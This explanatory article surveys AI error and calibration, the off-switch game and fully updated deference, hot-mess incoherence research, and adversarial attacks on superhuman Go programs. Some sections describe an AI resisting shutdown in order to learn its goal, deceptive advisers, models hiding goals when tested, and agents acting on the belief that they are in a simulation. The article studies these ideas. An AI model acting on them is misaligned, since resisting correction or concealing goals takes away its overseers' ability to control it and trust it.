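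*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much scoring rules matter. On a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on plain accuracy. But if a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and declining scored 0, o4-mini would average −2.10 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.46. A system that declined every question would score 0, higher than both.

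They propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. To test this, they took four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a simple method for reducing hallucination: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the question did not mention scoring, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models, which would discourage a developer from using it. When the question stated the rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

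Whether models follow a stated rule is less clear. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a confidence threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Without the line, some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stays the same. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

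The four larger models in the 2026 test did abstain more as the threshold rose, so size or training may matter. Moon's result still shows that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing its confidence against the stakes. An outside program can instead withhold answers whose estimated chance of being right is too low. In Moon's tests, at a threshold of 50%, this worked better than the instruction to abstain, but at 75% it worked worse when the program had been tuned on a different set of questions.

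Users rarely state a penalty, so a system's default caution also matters. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test of systems that look up documents before answering. The test did not tell the systems about its penalty of 4, which makes answering worthwhile only at 80% confidence or above. Training can change this default more directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

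Even a well-calibrated system withholds some correct answers when it abstains to avoid errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. A model discards fewer correct answers if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply, like the system described earlier that stated either 98% or 42%.

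### Weighing evidence that may be staged

A missing birthday leaves an agent with too little evidence, but an agent can also have plenty of evidence and not know whether it is genuine. Suppose an agent is 95% confident that it is in a simulation, so the odds that its situation is real are 1 to 19. For each new observation, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, multiplies these odds by the probability of the observation if the situation is real, divided by its probability in a simulation.

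Suppose an agent begins 95% confident that it is in a simulation, then makes independent observations that are each three times as probable in the real world as in the simulation. After three observations, the odds that the situation is real are 27 to 19, a probability of 59%. After six, they are 729 to 19, or 97%. A stronger initial belief delays this shift only a little. An agent that began 99.9% confident in the simulation would consider the situation more likely real than simulated after seven observations.

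The calculation supports Yudkowsky and Soares as long as the ratios stay well above 1, but a deceiver can lower them. If a better forgery makes each observation favour "real" by only 1.1 to 1, the agent needs 31 observations instead of three before it thinks "real" more likely. A perfect forgery produces every observation as often as reality would, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the agent should not change its belief, however intelligent it is. Intelligence can help an agent think of a test the forger did not prepare for, but only if such a test exists and the agent can run it.

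The possibility of a perfect simulation limits how confident the agent can become that its situation is real. If the agent splits its initial 95% probability of being in a simulation into 90% for a crude one and 5% for a perfect one, 5% remains for reality. Six observations that each favour reality over the crude simulation by 3 to 1 reduce the crude simulation to about 1%. Reality and the perfect simulation then stand at about 49% each, and further observations of this kind can never raise the probability of reality above 50%.

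An agent should be careful even when it thinks it is probably in a simulation. Suppose an action gains 1 point in a simulation and loses 10 in reality. The action is worth taking only if the chance that the situation is real is below one in eleven, or about 9%. If the agent starts at 5%, a single observation that is three times as likely in reality as in a simulation raises that chance to 14%, so the agent should stop.

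All this assumes that the agent reads the evidence correctly. An agent that treats every ratio as 1, perhaps by telling itself each time that a good simulation would include such details, remains 95% confident that it is in a simulation, however much evidence it sees. One that reads 3 to 1 as 1.5 to 1 puts the probability that its situation is real at only 37% after six observations. Anthropic's description of biased reasoning in the 2026 hacking exercises fits this kind of error. In these cases, a third party with the same observations could have found the truth.

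Agents can also give evidence too much weight. If a deceiver wrote six log entries that all rest on a single piece of information, the entries should count as one observation and bring the probability of "real" to 14%. An agent that treats them as independent will bring it to 97%. Deceivers can exploit this error more easily than they can build a perfect forgery, since they only have to repeat the same information in ways that look like separate confirmation.

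### Why a fallible system might accept correction

An agent that may be misreading its evidence has a reason to listen to others. Richard Loosemore criticizes common AI-risk scenarios on this basis, arguing that a superintelligence would know its own reasoning can fail. He imagines a gardening AI that sets out to pick strawberries and whose planning system concludes that it must use a flamethrower. The AI knows that this would leave smears of charcoal, and it can hear the people in the kitchen protesting. If it went ahead, it would be treating its planning as infallible despite overwhelming evidence that it isn't. Loosemore thinks it ludicrous to expect this of a superintelligence, which could stop and go into a safe mode instead.

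Loosemore's argument assumes that the AI is trying to do what the people in the kitchen want. If it had some other goal, their protests would be evidence that they disliked its plan, but not that the plan was a mistake. The AI could also know that it makes mistakes without knowing which of its decisions are mistaken. Any system that acts must sometimes go ahead despite a chance of being wrong, so the argument needs an account of when that chance is large enough to justify stopping.

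*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off. The person has a better idea than the robot of what the action is worth.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 on average. Deferring to a perfect overseer, who allows the action only when it is good, is worth 7. If the overseer instead makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 7 − 11.5*e*, which is more than 2.5 as long as *e* is below about 39%. In general, when acting is better than switching off, the highest error rate at which deferring is still better is the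 expected harm divided by the sum of the expected harm and the expected benefit.

| Believed chance of harm | Size of harm | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Overseer's error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 39% |
| 2% | 15 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 3% |
| 2% | 150 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 23% |

If the chance of harm falls to 2%, the robot should ignore an overseer who errs more than about 3% of the time. So as a system becomes more reliable, it has less reason to accept correction from people whose reliability stays the same, even if its only goal is to do what is best for them. Larger potential harm partly offsets this effect. If the harm is ten times as large, the robot should defer to an overseer who errs less than 23% of the time.

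Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. If the person always decides correctly, the robot never does better by disabling its off switch, and it does strictly worse if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reason is that the person's decision gives it free information. When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring is

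*σ*² × (responsiveness) − |*μ*| × (chance of being overruled).

Here responsiveness is how much more likely the person becomes, on average, to allow the action as its value rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch were pressed at random, for instance by lightning. An uncertain robot will therefore defer only if it also believes that the person's decisions track what is good. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

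The robot compares these values using its own beliefs, so calibration matters a great deal. Suppose it believes the chance of harm is 2% when it is really 30%, and the overseer errs 10% of the time. The robot will act without waiting, because the highest overseer error rate it will accept is 3%. Acting yields 2.5 on average, while deferring would have yielded 5.85. A system that badly underestimates the chance of harm is therefore more likely to refuse correction, even though correction would help it more.

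*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance that the original analysis of the game calls for. A robot that is too sure of what an irrational person wants has less reason to let them switch it off, but one that is too unsure asks too often to be of much use. Designers therefore can't fix the problem simply by making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants.

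### The objection from fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by letting them decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then choose for itself. Yudkowsky starts from this possibility in his article on *updated deference*, which objects to the whole approach.

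An AI that is unsure of its goal may let people shut it down because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. But it would usually do better to avoid shutdown, learn everything it can from watching them, and then pursue the goal itself. Once it had "fully updated", it would have no further reason to defer to them. A capable AI can predict this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

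In the worked example, if disabling the switch and studying the person would reveal the action's true value, that option is worth 7 minus the utility lost to the study. Deferring to a perfect overseer is worth the full 7, so the robot defers. If the overseer errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5.85, and the robot prefers to disable the switch if the utility lost to the study is less than 1.15.

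Yudkowsky mainly worries that the AI may be learning the wrong thing. Its designers must give it some rule for inferring what people want from how they behave. If the rule is flawed, the AI will arrive at a goal that people do not share even with perfect information, and it will then see mistakes even in an overseer who is never wrong about what people want. It will also resist attempts to change the rule. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* summarises the objection by saying that learning what people want is the easy step, and that even a misaligned AI would try to do it because the knowledge is useful.

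One proposed remedy is to make the AI believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people. But then it would learn nothing about its goal from their decision to shut it down, so it would have no reason to defer to them. If it could never resolve its uncertainty, it would act on the average of the possible goals, much like an AI with a fixed goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who worked on the off-switch game. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given the right one a probability of zero. An AI with broader initial uncertainty would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. He added that resisting shutdown to keep observing is itself an action, so the AI would have reason to ask about that too unless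 it were guaranteed to be harmless. He also said that if the AI ended up with a goal only 0.1% off, people would probably still be far better off than they could make themselves.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop asking once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that any rule people currently know how to write will end up far from human values at that point. A perfect rule would produce an AI that needs no correction, which is different from an AI that accepts correction when its rule is wrong.

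According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Mathematics can't settle this, because the answer depends on what rules designers can write and how accurately training instils them. Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone knows how to build this kind of uncertainty into systems trained the way today's are. Russell answered that future systems may combine such training with more programmable methods. The off-switch game therefore describes a reason a well-designed system could have to let humans switch it off, but does not predict how current language models will behave.

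Other researchers have tried to prevent the conflict by keeping an AI's attitude to shutdown separate from its other preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of Russell's framework, in which an AI learns what people want and helps them get it. The paper requires that the AI neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and that its preferences about shutdown and its other preferences not depend on each other.

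### When people should defer to the system

If the party that makes fewer mistakes should decide, people will sometimes have to defer to an AI. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum defines the *Principle of epistemic deference* as the view that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true. The off-switch arithmetic gives this some support. A person facing the original choice, with a 30% chance of harm, gets 2.5 by acting alone and about 6.9 by following an AI adviser that is wrong 1% of the time.

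But the principle is about what the AI believes, and people can see only what it tells them. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the adviser is deliberately misleading the person and always gives the wrong verdict. Its overall error rate is then about 41%, and the person does slightly better by ignoring it. A record of good advice doesn't rule out deception, since a deceptive adviser could be truthful for years and lie only when the stakes were high enough. Where people can't check the AI's work themselves, they don't have a reliable record to go by.

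## Experiments on ordinary error as models become more capable

Models make mistakes even when nobody tries to mislead them. How often depends on what they know and how readily they guess, and a single accuracy score doesn't separate the two. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that measures both. Models answer factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, without looking anything up and with no penalty for declining to answer. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, replaced the original 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000, leaving out those that had become too easy.

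The company reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the percentage of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The gap between the two figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. Fable 5.2 therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon that share was only 4%, the lowest of any model, so it answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly. But its net score was at most 64, so it can't have got more than about two thirds of them right.

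Which of the two is more reliable depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Fable 5.2 would score 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would beat it despite getting only half the questions right. A model that knows little can also have a low hallucination rate if it declines most questions. After the Gemini 4 family, the model with the lowest rate was LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

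The highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate have both improved a lot. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis at one point listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. Scores on the original and newer questions aren't directly comparable, but the newer questions are harder for most models, so the change of questions does not explain the gains.

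These improvements don't always occur in the same model, though. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the launch of Claude Fable 5, says the model ranked first on accuracy and 15th at avoiding wrong answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. More knowledge makes right answers more common, but how readily a model guesses depends partly on training, as the theory of right-or-wrong grading would predict.

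### Whether models can predict their own failures

Before starting a task, an agent needs to know whether it is likely to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve, but in the Llama and GPT families the more capable models were no better at this and no less overconfident. Only the Claude models improved on both counts as they became more capable.

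In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for a working program and charging $1 for a faulty one. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. A model would therefore earn nothing by declining every contract and nothing on average by accepting them all, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered. After each attempt the model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could see its whole record when the next offer came. The researchers ran 512 such sequences.

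GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, although it was no better than before at telling which tasks it could do. Turning down contracts at random would also have earned it nothing, so the profit came from using a rough sense of its own ability that it already had. For example, if it accepted half the contracts offered and succeeded at 65% of those, it would earn an average of 15 cents per contract offered.

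None of the models lost its overconfidence completely. Even after failing about half of their earlier tasks, they all predicted that they would succeed at more than half of the next ones. Their decisions were close to rational given those predictions, so the bad decisions came from the predictions, and a better decision rule would not have helped much. Overconfidence also leads the robot in the off-switch game to act when it should wait.

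In these two experiments, Barkan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. The third experiment allowed step-by-step reasoning. Ten models worked on 500 real software problems, using up to 70 tool calls on each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the problem. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their work than after the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

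The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and Barkan and colleagues warned that calibration could improve quickly. The result on long tasks is more worrying for oversight, because an agent that becomes more confident as it works is less likely to stop and ask for help when it has made a mistake.

### Errors that feed on earlier errors

Something similar can happen within a single long answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the factual claims in long answers from three families of open models and estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed between the beginning of an answer and the end. The largest models had 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so they were far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The table gives results for the Qwen3 family on one set of questions. The end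 rates and the rise in percentage points are calculated from Chakrabarti's starting rates and relative rises.

| Parameters (billions) | Unsupported claims at the start | Unsupported claims at the end | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 14% |
| 1.7 | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 49% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 87% |
| 8 | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 97% |
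| 14 | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82% |
| 32 | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 153% |

Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable depends on the last column, which compares each model's error rate at the end of its answers with its rate at the start. The largest model's error rate rises to two and a half times its starting level, while the smallest model's barely changes. Yet the largest model is still the most accurate at the end of its answers, and its accuracy there is higher than the starting accuracy of every other model except the three next largest. Measured in percentage points, accuracy falls most for the model with 4 billion parameters.

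The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation, has the same problem. It comes from a different set of questions, on which the error rate rose by 6% in relative terms for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 230% for the 32-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model already got 90% of its claims wrong at the start, so its error rate could not have risen by more than 11%. The results still support a narrower finding that matters in practice, which is that the first paragraph of a good model's answer is a poor guide to how accurate the rest will be.

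Chakrabarti's explanation is that one false claim makes another more likely. In answers that mixed true and false claims, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false one as after a true one in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in the model with 8 billion parameters. The larger model was still less likely to make a false claim after both true and false ones, and its rate after true claims was 29%, compared with 74% for the smallest model. A model picks each word from several candidates, partly by chance. The word then becomes part of the text, and the model continues as though it were settled.

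To test this, Chakrabarti had a stronger model score the candidate words at risky moments, and shifted the choice away from words on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. Across six models, this removed between 35% and 74% of the later unsupported claims. This shows that the choice of words at those moments causes much of the later error, although the fix requires a stronger model.

The errors that follow the first one are also harder to detect, because the model tends to stay consistent with a mistake once it is in the text. One common detection method is to sample several continuations from a model and measure how much their meanings differ, on the theory that a model making something up will produce something different each time. This signal was 28 to 34% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run, and the claims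 that followed another were nearly four times as common as the first ones.

### The hot mess theory

In a 2023 essay, *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent things tend to be less consistent. He argued that a very capable AI might therefore fail as a "hot mess", whose actions serve no particular goal. Many people who worry about superintelligence instead imagine a machine that pursues one wrong goal very consistently.

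The evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions, 60 in all. Five others ranked the 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. None of them knew the hypothesis. In every category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

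A survey like this can only measure impressions, and the question combined at least two things: whether an entity has a single simple goal and whether it undermines itself. A thermostat would score higher than Google on the first because it does only one thing, but a company with hundreds of aims can still pursue each of them competently.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, tried to replace impressions with a measurement. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into the two parts introduced earlier:

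error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose a model estimates a quantity, and its answers are 4 units too high on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Its squared bias is 16 and its variance is 9, so its total error is 25 and its error-incoherence is 9/25, or 36%. A better model's answers are 1 unit too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 4, so its total error is 5, but its error-incoherence is 4/5, or 80%. The better model is less biased and, in the everyday sense, more consistent. Its error-incoherence is higher only because squared bias fell by a larger proportion than variance did.

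For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a task's automatic checks the model's code passed on each run. If the model passes a check in a share *m* of its runs, the average squared error is 1 − *m*, the squared bias is (1 − *m*)² and the variance is *m*(1 − *m*). The error-incoherence for that check, which is the variance divided by the average squared error, is therefore *m*. If a model's pass rate on a check rises from 10% to 90%, its error-incoherence also rises from 10% to 90%. For a task with several checks, the measure is the average pass rate, with each check weighted by how often the model fails it. A high figure means that most failures happen on checks that the model usually passes, where running it again would probably work.

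### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so all the models are now old. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, 500 real software problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one safety question, which the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

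Hägele and colleagues first sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence was highest on the questions with the longest reasoning, and it was also higher on software tasks where a model took more actions. They call this their most robust finding.

The result does not follow trivially from question difficulty. Models reason longer and make more mistakes on harder questions, but more mistakes do not necessarily mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. In the coding measure, when a model fails a given check more often, variance makes up a smaller share of its error on that check, because its failures become more predictable. Difficulty alone could therefore have raised or lowered the figure.

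To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting each question's attempts at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, so the difference must lie in how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the right answer is A and a model chooses it 40% of the time. If every other attempt gives B, then B wins a majority vote, and error-incoherence, measured with squared error on the choices, is 40%. If the other attempts divide equally between B, C and D, then A wins the vote and error-incoherence is 60%.

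Critics point out that even this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look right, while a long one can do so for any option. The pattern would then come from the questions themselves and would hold for anyone who answered them. The experiment can't rule this out, but the correlation is still enough for someone who only wants to know when repeating a question is worthwhile.

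Deliberately giving a model more room to reason, by contrast, raised accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So longer reasoning does not in itself make errors more incoherent. A model that happens to reason for longer than usual on a question may be doing so because it is having some kind of trouble.

Averaging *E* independent attempts divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, averaged them in groups of up to 32, and found that variance fell as the theory predicts. In the numerical example, averaging four attempts would reduce the older model's error only from 25 to 18.25, but the better model's from 5 to 2. Averaging therefore removes a larger share of the error as bias shrinks. It is much less useful to an agent acting in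 the world, which usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

### The mixed effect of scale

Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the change in the mix of errors depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions fell as models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, and Hägele and colleagues describe that rise as noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 had broadly similar results, except that Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

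Variance's share of the error rose most clearly with model size in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that a network learns the right target before it learns to reach a target reliably. The networks always chose their most probable next step, so the variance here is the scatter of their final positions from different starting points, not the difference between repeated attempts at one problem.

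Critics argue that this is weak evidence about AI with the wrong goals. They say a small network ends up in the wrong place because it is bad at the task, not because it is pursuing another goal, so its bias is not a small-scale version of the bias of a capable system with a different goal. They also say the paper emphasised the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, although incoherence stayed level or fell in most comparisons. For Gemma 3, for instance, it fell on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions.

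Much of the dispute arose because "incoherence" ordinarily means muddled thinking or self-defeating behaviour. The measure, however, would give a score close to 100% to a model that makes one mistake in a million, never the same one twice. It also counts deliberate variation as a fault when answers are scored against a single right answer, even in a game like poker, where a good player has to be unpredictable.

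After the criticism, the researchers revised their blog post and paper. The revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence" and explicitly defines it as a share of error, separate from the amount of error. Its abstract calls the effect of scale "experiment dependent", and the blog post calls the relationship inconsistent. But the paper still often describes the models themselves as incoherent, and one caption still begins by saying that larger and more intelligent systems are "often more incoherent".

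The researchers still hold a weaker form of their main conclusion. They see the results as one piece of evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. In the blog post's example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Their theoretical argument is that very few of the possible systems that turn one state into the next behave as though they were optimising for a fixed goal, so a language model should not be expected to do so without a lot of training. Critics replied that very few such systems write grammatical English either, and that language models do it because developers train them to. Developers are now working just as hard to train agents to complete long, difficult tasks. The theoretical argument therefore gives little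 reason to expect incoherence to last, though it doesn't show which kind of error training will remove first.

Hidden goals are a harder problem for the conclusion. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show up as bias, provided the test gave it an occasion to pursue that goal. If it had a reason to look well behaved, it would answer the science questions and fix the software as well as it could, leaving only its honest mistakes to measure. The experiments show what kind of honest mistakes these models made, but not how often such a model would hide a goal, because nothing in them would bring one out.

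The results also do not cover a system that reliably does what its developers rewarded when they rewarded the wrong thing, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. They divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers intended. They worry that the second gap would come to dominate as greater capability shrinks both variance and the first gap. The danger would then lie increasingly in badly chosen objectives, which would cause the same errors on every attempt.

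### Why a fixed test understates error

More capable models usually make fewer mistakes on the same questions. Artificial Analysis' rankings, the starting rates in Chakrabarti's table and the Qwen3 results in the hot mess paper all suggest this. But people also change what they ask as models improve.

Suppose an older model gets 5% of easy tasks and 40% of hard tasks wrong, and a newer one gets 2% and 20% wrong. On a fixed test in which nine tasks in ten are easy, the error rate falls from 8.5% to 3.8%. But if people respond by giving the newer model hard tasks seven times in ten, it gets 14.6% of its actual work wrong. That is more than the older model's 8.5% on the easier mix, even though the newer model is more accurate on both kinds of task. The same thing happens when tasks become longer rather than harder, because errors accumulate over many steps, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

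A model's measured error rate can rise when a testing company removes easy questions, even if the model has not changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a set of 70 research-level physics problems, 30 of which seven leading models solved on all five attempts. The company now uses only the other 40 for its overall ranking. A model that solves the 30 easy problems and 26 of the rest gets 20% wrong on the full set and 35% wrong on the reduced one. Most models' scores also fell when the company removed the easy questions from its factual test.

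A test pruned in this way overstates the error rate for someone who still asks easy questions. A model's error rate depends on the mix of tasks it is given, so neither score is its one true error rate. To estimate how often a system will be wrong in use, a tester would have to draw tasks from what people currently ask it, and update them as those requests change.

Using models for harder work may also change which errors users see. If longer reasoning continues to come with mistakes that vary more between attempts, repeating a question will expose a larger share of the errors on hard questions than on easy ones. But users have little reason to repeat a question when the agent is overconfident in its answer.

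All of these measurements also require someone to know the right answer. As models move on to problems that no person has solved, error rates will not include their mistakes on those problems unless the solutions are much easier to check than to find.

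## Experiments that try to mislead capable systems

A system can be right almost every time and still be easy to deceive, because a deceiver can look for the few inputs on which it fails and use them repeatedly. Suppose a program misjudges one position in a million. This hardly matters against ordinary opponents, but an opponent who knows how to reach such a position can win every game. Researchers therefore have to attack a system to find out how well it resists deception. Some of the clearest results come from the board game Go.

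### Superhuman Go programs and a weak opponent

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search explores possible continuations. When KataGo examines about 4,000 positions per move, it is much stronger than any human player.

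In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and trained the attacker again. The new attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, and then capture the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

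The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, but it beats a program that beats professionals. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

Wang and colleagues had chosen Go because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. In an idealised version of self-play, a program learns a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, the program trains only against opponents that play as it does, so positions that neither side would create rarely arise, and it isn't penalised for misjudging them. Its win rate against strong players measures its skill in the positions those players reach. More search helped only a little, presumably because the search relies on the same network to judge where each line of play leads.

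KataGo's developer then added positions from the ring attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But the attacker then trained further against it, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then couldn't recover because of the rule against repeating a position.

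The second defence, an arms race, made attacks harder but did not stop them. Over nine rounds, a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker learned to beat the defender. The final defender beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker won 42% of games even when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.

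KataGo's developer suspected that the fault lay in the type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might never learn to judge a large ring. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which can relate any two points on the board directly. It lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it. They now think self-play is the most likely cause of the weakness. The ring attacks all look much alike to a person, and a novice who has learned to stop one can stop the others, whereas the programs learned to stop each variation separately.

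Later work has reduced the weakness. In a 2025 conference paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two types of network and cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang's team, and the earlier defences had all also done well against an attack that didn't adapt to them. An attacker that trains against the new network would be a harder test.

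In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in ordinary play. Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The deciding game was a contest over territory without fierce fighting. The ring attack, by contrast, needs no head start and works even when the program using it is one that amateurs can beat.

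### Pressure towards a conclusion

A user may be able to get a false conclusion from a language model just by mentioning which answer would be welcome. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) sets out two plausible views of how capability affects this. On the first, a more capable model should be better at telling evidence from pressure, and its conclusions should be harder to shift because they have firmer support. On the second, a more capable model can find more defensible ways to run the same analysis and infer more quickly what the user wants, so it has more ways to reach the welcome answer. Training on human ratings could strengthen the second effect if raters prefer answers that match their expectations.

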